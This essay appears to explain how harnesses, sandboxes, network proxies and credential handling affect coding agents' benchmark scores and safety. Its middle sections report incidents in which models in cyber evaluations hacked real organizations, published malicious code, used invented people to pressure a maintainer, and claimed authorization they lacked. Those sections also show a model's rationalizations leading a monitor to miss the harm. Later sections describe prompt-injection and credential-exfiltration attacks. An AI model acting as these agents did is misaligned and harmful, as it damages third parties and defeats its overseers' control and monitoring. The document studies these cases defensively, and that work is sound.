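Network access can matter more than memory, because the solutions to many benchmark tasks are online. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the later history of each project, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because 71%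 of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix from GitHub. In Dan and colleagues' tests, only 5% of Claude Opus 5's attempts contacted sites that host code.

These findings also matter for the LLM-in-Sandbox results, because those agents had internet access and solutions to well-known competition problems are easy to find online. Cheng's team reworded the problems and inspected a sample of the runs, which makes copying less likely but does not rule it out.

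Where the work is graded can also change a score. Some agents in Dan's tests could not download a package they needed, so they made a substitute outside the code they submitted. Their work passed in the container they had used but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a clean copy. Grading can also fail correct work. In the original version of SWE-bench Pro, 44 attempts failed because the grading program could not install its tests over files the agents had edited. Sometimes a benchmark's environments don't run at all. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

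### A score for the whole combination

One might hope to separate these influences by giving each its own number of points, so that a computer would be worth the same amount to every model. Two models in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics test show why this fails:

| Model | No computer | Computer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0% | 32.5% | −13.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0% | 41.5% | +15.5 |

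If the model and the computer contributed independently, the two differences would be equal. They are 29 points apart, and adding the computer reverses which model scores higher. Statisticians call this an interaction. OpenCode trails with one model and leads with another, which is an interaction between model and harness. In the statistics task, a memory limit hurt only the models that started by installing large packages, which is an interaction between model and environment. An average over many models can hide such effects. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, yet it lowered Inkling's score by up to 7.5 points.

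For this reason, Dan's team reports each result for a model, its reasoning setting and its harness together. A full description would also include the memory and time limits, the network rules and where grading happens. Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun alongside any difference between harnesses. A developer choosing an agent for the library could learn more from running each candidate several times on the project's old bugs, in the container the agent will use, than from a two-point lead on a leaderboard.

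## What the agent is told about its environment

An agent needs a description of its environment, which it gets from the prompt and from the results of its own commands. Either source can mislead it. A developer at a library might write "this is a test copy of the loan database" but connect the agent to the real one, so that the agent deletes real loans while trying out a repair. Or a command might time out because one server is down, and the model might conclude that the container has no network connection.

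A limit on an agent can be stated in the prompt, such as "you have no internet access", enforced by the machine, the network or the account, such as a database login without permission to change records, or both. The message in which Codex describes its sandbox states limits that the sandbox also enforces. If a stated limit is not enforced, the agent may discover that it is false before anyone else does.

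### Six runs in a supposedly offline simulation

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

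All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and neither company knew. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the data. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that normally block misuse.

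Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

| Model | Runs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognized each time that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, rejected the idea and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Treated the systems as simulated for most of the run, then recognized a real company and stopped |

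The fictional target given to Opus 4.7 shared its name with a real company. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When automated security scanners ran the code, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

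Anthropic warned that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models, the exercises and the evidence each model saw all differed. The company noted that only its newest model had stopped, which would fit a trend toward better behavior, but said it needed more tests to be confident. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, also doesn't measure how often a model will attack a real system once it reaches one, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have gone online, whether or not it did.

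### Anthropic's second assessment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had carried out their assigned task while working from a false description of their environment. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove the description wrong.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised this view. The company still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's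 beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

The first search had missed transcripts showing that, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also entered an outside system. This brought the number of incidents to four. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

To study the models' reasoning, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly labeled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Bias may not explain all of this gap. The copies had not read the prompt that described an offline simulation, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself.

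Replaying parts of the transcripts gives stronger evidence. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point, changed what it could see, and counted how often it continued. In replays that began shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code, adding evidence that the network was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took the next step in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

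Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. Evidence about permission did:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

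After the notice, nearly all the remaining access was read-only and involved no attempt to get past a login. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that it had no authorization. It had enough information to doubt its authority but rarely questioned it unprompted.

The July report's most encouraging fact, the research model's decision to stop, turned out to be partly luck. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognized the real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did so when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did so when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. Believing that a system was real therefore strongly affected this model's conduct,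 but the model seldom arrived at that belief without help.

Mythos 5's stated beliefs also changed as its run went on. When the researchers paused the transcript soon after the model had chosen its plan and asked whether it might affect real systems, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250, fell to almost zero after the first compaction, and rose to about 40% after the second. The summary made during compaction may keep the conclusion that an environment is simulated but drop the observations that count against it, although one transcript is not enough to show that this happened.

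Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. The replays started from transcripts that already contained many questionable steps, which may have made further ones more likely. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's separate October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. METR (2026) also ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

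### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, so false information about the network cannot explain why some of them acted out of scope. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, and it wanted to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

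In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

The 21% share of Mythos 5 runs with such actions is not comparable to the far lower share in Anthropic's search. AISI counted runs of one difficult exercise in which every agent was online, whereas Anthropic counted runs of many exercises with many models.

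AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits. It said such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behavior, because agents acted the same way in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

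The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports another case at Meta, where a testing error put a model online and it exploited a vulnerability at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

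### When a model says that the situation is fake

Both organizations later rebuilt their incidents as full simulations, which let them test models from the start of a task. In Anthropic's version, the only solution to the exercise lay outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

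In all of these harmful runs, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment a simulation, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and described the people or accounts it encountered as bots or actors.

The models may show less restraint because they think nobody can get hurt, or they may choose an action first and then find a reason to call it harmless. Anthropic's simulation cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because the models were right that it was a simulation. The program running the test was also designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rates probably overstate how often it would occur elsewhere.

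AISI's experiments provide some evidence for the second reading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated. They found similar, though less prominent, results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a test.

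XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because they are better trained or because they are more aware of being tested. If awareness is the cause, the lower rates may not carry over to real work.

Anthropic suspects that training may also have taught models to assume their environment is simulated when they are unsure, because many training tasks use imitation websites and applications. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true in those cases.

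Anthropic also trains models on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards them for accepting failure. It left an early set of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of concerns that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

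Agents doing ordinary programming work can show the same tendency. Anthropic gave models software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing a simulated sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all these simulations, but the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse on this test.

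A model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead the software monitoring it. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published malicious code. When the transcript included the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% without the reasoning. For the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, so hiding the reasoning would have let that incident go undetected.

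### What a description of scope can do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false, and the model may infer that whatever it has reached must be part of the simulation. Anthropic also recommends that every prompt list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.

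For the library agent, the developer could replace "you have no access to the live database" with something more useful:

```
Use only the database named loans_test.
Do not connect to any other database.
If loans_test is missing, or the work seems to need
another database, stop and tell me.
```

These lines give the agent a name to check and something to do if the check fails. They would not help if the developer had named the live database `loans_test` by mistake.

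Anthropic thinks it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept Claude off the internet in the July incidents, but reports no experiment comparing the two phrasings. The closest evidence comes from the Mythos 5 replays. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the latest message was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 55% when the reminder was one turn old and in 40% when it was three turns old. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

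The incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so by the time a model reached an outside system, an instruction in the opening prompt could have been hundreds of actions old, or compaction might have removed it. But the replays began after Mythos 5 had already chosen its approach, and an instruction at the start might have kept it from choosing that approach.

It also helps to tell the agent how to stop. The research model began looking for other systems after the exercise automatically shut down its target. When Anthropic replayed that moment with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns every time. The command for ending the task also has to work. In the fourth incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task with the command provided, but a fault in the harness prevented this. The model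 tried to end the task seven more times, and between those attempts it entered a third party's system.

A clear scope helps most when the agent is uncertain about its authority, as Opus 4.7 was, and less when a model reinterprets the wording to get around a restriction. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was explicitly prohibited from attacking outside systems but reasoned that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

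Telling an agent that its environment is isolated does not isolate it. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and run a monitor that is given the scope and can end the run. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In the library example, a read-only login protects the loan records even if the developer describes the database incorrectly or the agent mistakes it for a copy.

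## How a sandbox separates the agent from other systems

A sandbox limits what an agent can do with files, networks and programs regardless of the prompt, just as the read-only login limits what it can do with the loan records. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer. An operating system has to protect its data even when a user is tricked into running a malicious program. They argue that the software around a model should also protect its data, even when someone has manipulated the model.

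### One command, from the harness to the kernel

When the library agent issues a tool call to run `pytest`, the harness starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The process can calculate by itself, but to open a file, contact a server or start another program, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandbox limits take effect when the process makes a system call.

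In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a sandbox they built for Linux. The harness creates a new process, which applies the limits to itself, waits until a supervising program outside the sandbox is ready, and only then starts the command. Every process that the command launches inherits the limits, so a test that starts a second program gains no extra access.

For the library's tests, the limits might work like this:

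| Request during the test run | Type of limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Read `fines.py` and Python's own libraries | File | Allowed |
| Change a file elsewhere in the developer's home folder | File | Refused |
| Shut down the developer's text editor | Process | Refused |
| Connect to an outside server | Network | Refused |
| Start a 101st process when the limit is 100 | Resource | Refused |
| Use more memory than the limit | Resource | The sandbox ends the process |

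After a refusal, `pytest` receives an error code and usually prints a message such as "permission denied", which the harness adds to the prompt.

The kernel can apply a fixed rule, such as a list of readable folders, on its own. Other decisions depend on details known only when a program makes a request, such as the address it wants to contact. In Sandlock, the kernel holds requests that need such a decision until the supervising program has checked them. The check raises the time for a small network exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model call takes.

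### Isolation technologies

On Linux, Landlock limits a process to listed folders and network ports. Seccomp blocks system calls that an ordinary program should not need, but it cannot easily filter calls by the file they refer to, so developers often combine it with Landlock. Bubblewrap runs a process with only selected folders visible, some of them read-only, and can also remove its network access. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile that lists what a process and all its descendants may do.

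Coding agents combine these parts differently. Codex uses Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly on Linux, and it also uses Seatbelt on macOS, even though Apple deprecated it in 2016. Its developers rejected containers because they would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines because they started too slowly and used too much memory (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*).

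The packaged files in a container come from an image, which many containers can share. The kernel can limit each container's memory and processor time through control groups, which Wang and Zheng consider stronger against hostile code than their own resource limits. In the LLM-in-Sandbox experiments, Cheng and colleagues used one 1.1 GB image for every task, and each container needed about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak. But all the containers on a machine share a kernel, so a flaw in it could affect all of them.

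gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. When a program in the container asks to read a file, gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) explains, gVisor's own code handles the request, and the program cannot make system calls directly to the host. Intercepting the calls takes time. gVisor (2021) put the overhead at about 800 nanoseconds per call, compared with 70 for an ordinary Linux call. At that rate, a million calls would take about 0.7 seconds longer. The project has since introduced a faster method. gVisor's *Performance Guide* adds that reading and writing memory carries no extra cost, so a program that compares loan dates already in memory should run at normal speed, while one that opens thousands of small files will slow down. Some Linux programs do not work in gVisor at all.

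A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate the machine from the host. Firecracker creates very small virtual machines, called microVMs, with a minimal kernel (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). Amazon's Lambda service has used it since 2018. Code that takes control of the kernel inside a microVM still has to get past the virtual machine's boundary to reach the host.

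WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, which run inside another program called a runtime. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls and can use only the functions that the runtime gives it. Pirch and colleagues describe an open-source agent, IronClaw, that runs some of its tools this way and lets them reach only the agent's workspace and approved web addresses. WebAssembly suits small tools written for the purpose better than a general shell, because existing programs must first be compiled for it.

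| Technology | Shared with the host | What must be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | Kernel and permitted files | Kernel, rules and any supervising program | About 5 ms to start in Sandlock |
| Bubblewrap | Kernel and visible folders | Kernel and the program that sets up the view | About 30 ms to start |
| Seatbelt | macOS kernel and permitted files | macOS and the profile | Cursor's developers give no figure |
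| Container | Kernel | Kernel and container software | About 300 ms to start |
| gVisor | Kernel, through a narrower interface | gVisor and the kernel | About 200 ms to start, and slower system calls |
| Firecracker | Hardware and the host's virtualization software | Processor, virtualization software and Firecracker | Under 125 ms to start, and under 5 MB of memory |
| WebAssembly | Runtime's process and the kernel | Runtime and the functions it provides | Varies by runtime; programs need compiling |

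The Firecracker figures come from the paper *Firecracker*, and the other startup times come from Wang and Zheng. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and the container system Docker, on one laptop-class computer, and give rough values for the other systems. In their test, a database server ran at normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of normal speed in Docker.

Startup time matters most when every command gets a new environment. If a container takes 0.3 seconds to start, running fifty commands in separate new containers would add 15 seconds of startup time, compared with 0.3 seconds if they all ran in one container. Preparing the contents can take longer than starting the environment. *SpecBox* (2026) notes that saved microVM states cut boot time to milliseconds but that connecting tools and data still causes delays, and *Readie* (2026) attributes long startup times to loading packages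 and datasets.

Over a whole task, waiting for the model usually takes more time than the sandbox adds. *Airlock* (2026) tested a virtual-machine sandbox with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Local work took 33% longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls made up more than 70% of the total. Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose a less isolated environment for an agent like the library's.

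### Network rules and proxies

The simplest rule is to block all network access, which Codex does by default for commands it runs on a developer's computer. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can download the packages a project needs, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access.

When an agent needs a network connection, an egress allowlist limits it to approved destinations. A proxy, a program that passes on network traffic, usually enforces the list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct connection to the internet, only a local channel to a proxy. The proxy checks each requested domain and prompts the user about new ones. The command cannot edit the proxy's rules because the proxy runs outside the sandbox.

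A list for the library might contain these entries:

```
pypi.org                  allow
*.library.example         allow
members.library.example   deny
```

Under Codex's rules, the agent could download Python packages from `pypi.org` and contact `catalog.library.example`. It could not contact `members.library.example`, because a deny rule overrides an allow rule. Codex also blocks addresses on the local network by default, even when an allowed domain name resolves to one. This protects internal servers that may have no password because nobody outside the building can normally reach them.

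OpenAI applies similar rules to its own use of Codex. OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

An allowlist controls where data goes, but a permitted site that provides code for download may also accept uploads. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use everything the domain offers. The company learned this from an outside report showing that a user's files could leave Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, through an approved address. The proxy had checked the destination correctly, and it now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential.

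Rules can be narrower than a whole domain. Sandlock, for example, can permit requests that read loan counts from a server and refuse requests that send data to it. But most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy can check these details only if programs in the sandbox accept a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt their traffic. Otherwise it can check little more than the destination.

Network rules also have to cover every channel an agent can use. An allowlist for web pages does not protect the library's data if the agent can email anyone. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used personal agents and found that only NemoClaw applied network rules to all such channels.

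### Credentials outside the sandbox

To count the incorrect fines, the library agent may need a key for the loan service. If the key is in a file inside the sandbox, the agent and any program it runs can read it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, advises developers never to put secrets, even secrets that expire quickly, in a sandbox.

A proxy can add the key on the way out instead. In OpenAI's hosted service, Xu and colleagues explain, the model and the container see only a placeholder. A request from the library agent would work roughly like this:

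```
Request in the container:   read loans.library.example/count
                            key = LOANS_KEY
Check by the proxy:         may LOANS_KEY go to this address?  yes
Request to the service:     read loans.library.example/count
                            key = the real key
```

The proxy inserts the real key only for approved destinations. If the agent sends the same request elsewhere, the recipient gets a useless placeholder.

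The online version of Claude Code handles access to code repositories in a similar way. The agent has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent sends changes, the proxy checks, among other things, that they go to the branch chosen for the session, and only then attaches the real access token. Codex's cloud version instead makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts.

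Where the harness runs also affects whether a secret can stay outside the sandbox. LangChain points out that if the whole agent runs in the sandbox, the key for calling the model has to be there too. If the harness runs outside and sends in only the commands, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, its keys and history stay outside as well, but the network adds a short delay to each command. Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of its virtual machine because the agent could not respond to the user whenever the machine failed to start.

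Keeping a key out of the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. An agent that never sees the library's key can still use it through the proxy to change loans, unless the key is read-only.

### A hidden instruction in a reader's message

Suppose the developer asks the library agent to summarize complaints about fines. The project contains a folder of messages from readers and a private file, `members.csv`, with names and home addresses. The agent has internet access to install packages. One message contains an instruction for the agent to send the member list to an outside address.

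If the model follows this text, the agent reads the private file and sends its contents. The attack needs all three conditions: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Wang and Zheng use Simon Willison's name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta". Each limit on the agent prevents a different part of the harm:

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
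| No access to `members.csv` | The agent cannot read the member list | It can send other files it can read |
| No route to the outside address | The list cannot go to that address | The list may appear in the summary, or reach a permitted site |
| Read-only project folder | The agent cannot damage the code | It can still read files and send their contents |
| Loan service key held by a proxy | Nobody can copy the key | The agent can still use the key's permissions |
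| Limits on memory and processes | A faulty command cannot overload the computer | The agent can still read and send data |

The agent can summarize the complaints without the member list, so hiding the list does not interfere with this task. Blocking the network helps protect everything else, including private details in the messages. Anthropic recommends using file and network limits together partly because an agent that can change any file on the computer may be able to weaken its network limits.

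Some tasks need all three conditions, and Wang and Zheng suggest dividing these tasks into stages with different limits. One stage could read the messages without access to the network or the member list, and a later stage could use the network without access to the messages. Text passed from one stage to the next can still be misleading, but passing on only the number of complaints of each type leaves much less room for a hidden instruction than a written summary would.

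These limits also work when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for departures from the user's wishes has little to detect here, because the user submitted the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

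### Approval prompts and command filters

An approval prompt shows the user a command and asks for permission to run it. This can prevent mistakes that a sandbox permits, such as deleting a library function from a folder the agent is allowed to change. It works only if the user reads the command and understands what it will do.

Users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look more closely at some requests than at others.

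Anthropic also tested how closely people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Developers may be more careful with real work, because the testers used a practice environment where a mistake could not hurt their own projects. It is harder to attribute the decline within a session to these low stakes, because they did not change.

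Many users also turn prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. The rule often covered every command starting with `python`, which permits nearly anything a program can do. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks disabled.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because commands that stay within its limits need no approval. Anthropic found 84% fewer prompts in its own use of Claude Code, and Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts prompts and the other counts stops. Both measure convenience rather than how much harm the sandbox prevents. But if developers pay less attention with each prompt, one who sees 16 a day instead of 100 is more likely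 to notice a dangerous one.

A command filter checks the text of a command against rules, such as one that refuses any command starting with the name of a download program. Filters catch mistakes and can alert a developer to unusual behavior, but they are weak boundaries because the text of a command such as `python update.py` does not show what it will do. The kernel's limits apply to what a command does, whatever its name. Wang and Zheng let developers inspect the names and arguments of commands in Sandlock, but they advise using this information only to record an event or tighten other limits.

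Some harnesses use a language model as the filter. Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier that a harmful command was safe, a problem that affected Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

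The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases, missing about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which Claude exceeded what an employee had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but possibly worse for those who carefully review every command.

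OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a separate approval policy. The sandbox limits what a command can do, and the policy sets when the agent must ask for approval, usually to do something the sandbox doesn't allow. A person or a reviewing model can then answer the request.

### When limits block legitimate work

Tight limits can prevent an agent from doing its job. If the library's tests need a package that is missing from the container, an agent without network access cannot download it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

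Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this drawback for twelve models, each in a coding harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared an open environment with two restricted ones. In the less strict one, the agent worked as an ordinary user instead of an administrator. The stricter one also made system folders read-only and limited network traffic to 205 domains that developers commonly use.

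Under the strictest limits, every model solved fewer tasks and cost more. The losses ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, whose costs rose by 167%, to 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5, whose costs rose by 21%. Seven tasks had become impossible because they required something the limits forbade. On the other 82, the average outcomes were:

| Outcome | Open environment | Ordinary user | All limits |
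|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights alone caused about three quarters of the drop in solved tasks. The network and file limits, which protect most against the attack on the member list, lowered the success rate by less than another two percentage points, although they added to the cost.

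The agents rarely stopped looking for another way to finish, such as building a missing tool from its source code. In 100 attempts at one compilation task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded as often as it did without limits, but the median cost nearly tripled.

The experiment may overstate the loss for a well-designed harness, because nobody told the agents about the limits and they saw only the errors that commands returned. Betts and colleagues found that agents in Cursor often repeated a blocked command unchanged. When the harness named the limit responsible and sometimes suggested asking for more access, the agents recovered much better and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark.

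The main reply to the objection is that limits do not have to be the same for every task. Zed, a code editor, blocks network requests and writing outside the project by default, but Zed lets the agent request temporary access and shows the user which permission it wants and why. For the library, the developer could set these limits:

```
Always:           read and change the project folder
While installing: connect to pypi.org
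For the audit:    read the loan database
Anything else:    ask, and give a reason
```

An agent's network access can change during a task, so that the agent can connect to `pypi.org` while it installs packages but not while it reads messages from strangers. With Sandlock, the harness can withdraw network access once it detects that the tests have begun.

The results of Davidovich's team also suggest how to find the necessary exceptions in advance. On the 50 of 82 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest limits, the agents' success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the other 32, where that solution failed and the researchers had to write a new one, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before giving the work to an agent, a company could run its usual build and test commands under the proposed limits and widen them where those commands fail.

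Widening access on request brings back approval prompts and the fatigue they cause. It works best when requests are rare and specific. A user can judge "Connect to pypi.org until the installation finishes" much more easily than a long shell command, and approving it in a hurry does less damage.

### What isolation leaves exposed

A sandbox cannot protect data that the agent has permission to use. An agent that may change the project can introduce a fault, and one that can both read a file and contact an outside server may leak the file. A sandbox also does not keep the data an agent handles from the company that runs the model. Anthropic reminds users that their prompts and the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic's servers.

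Every sandbox shares parts with its host, and flaws in the kernel, virtualization software or processor can weaken the separation. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not cover kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs where customers who do not trust each other share a machine. The newest parts may deserve the most suspicion. Anthropic reports that established components such as gVisor held up across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself failed.

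A sandbox may also cover less than its users assume. Neither Codex's sandbox nor Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands covers MCP servers. Claude Code's also does not cover the agent's built-in file tools, unless the whole agent runs inside a container or virtual machine. The developers of Pi, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, left out a partial sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

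Configuration errors can remove a limit without anyone noticing, as happened in Anthropic's evaluations that were supposed to be offline. Davidovich and colleagues guarded against this by testing every restriction before each run. Their system checked that forbidden actions failed and permitted ones worked, and discarded the environment if any required test gave the wrong result.

Strong isolation can also make an agent harder to observe. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but says this does not replace live monitoring.

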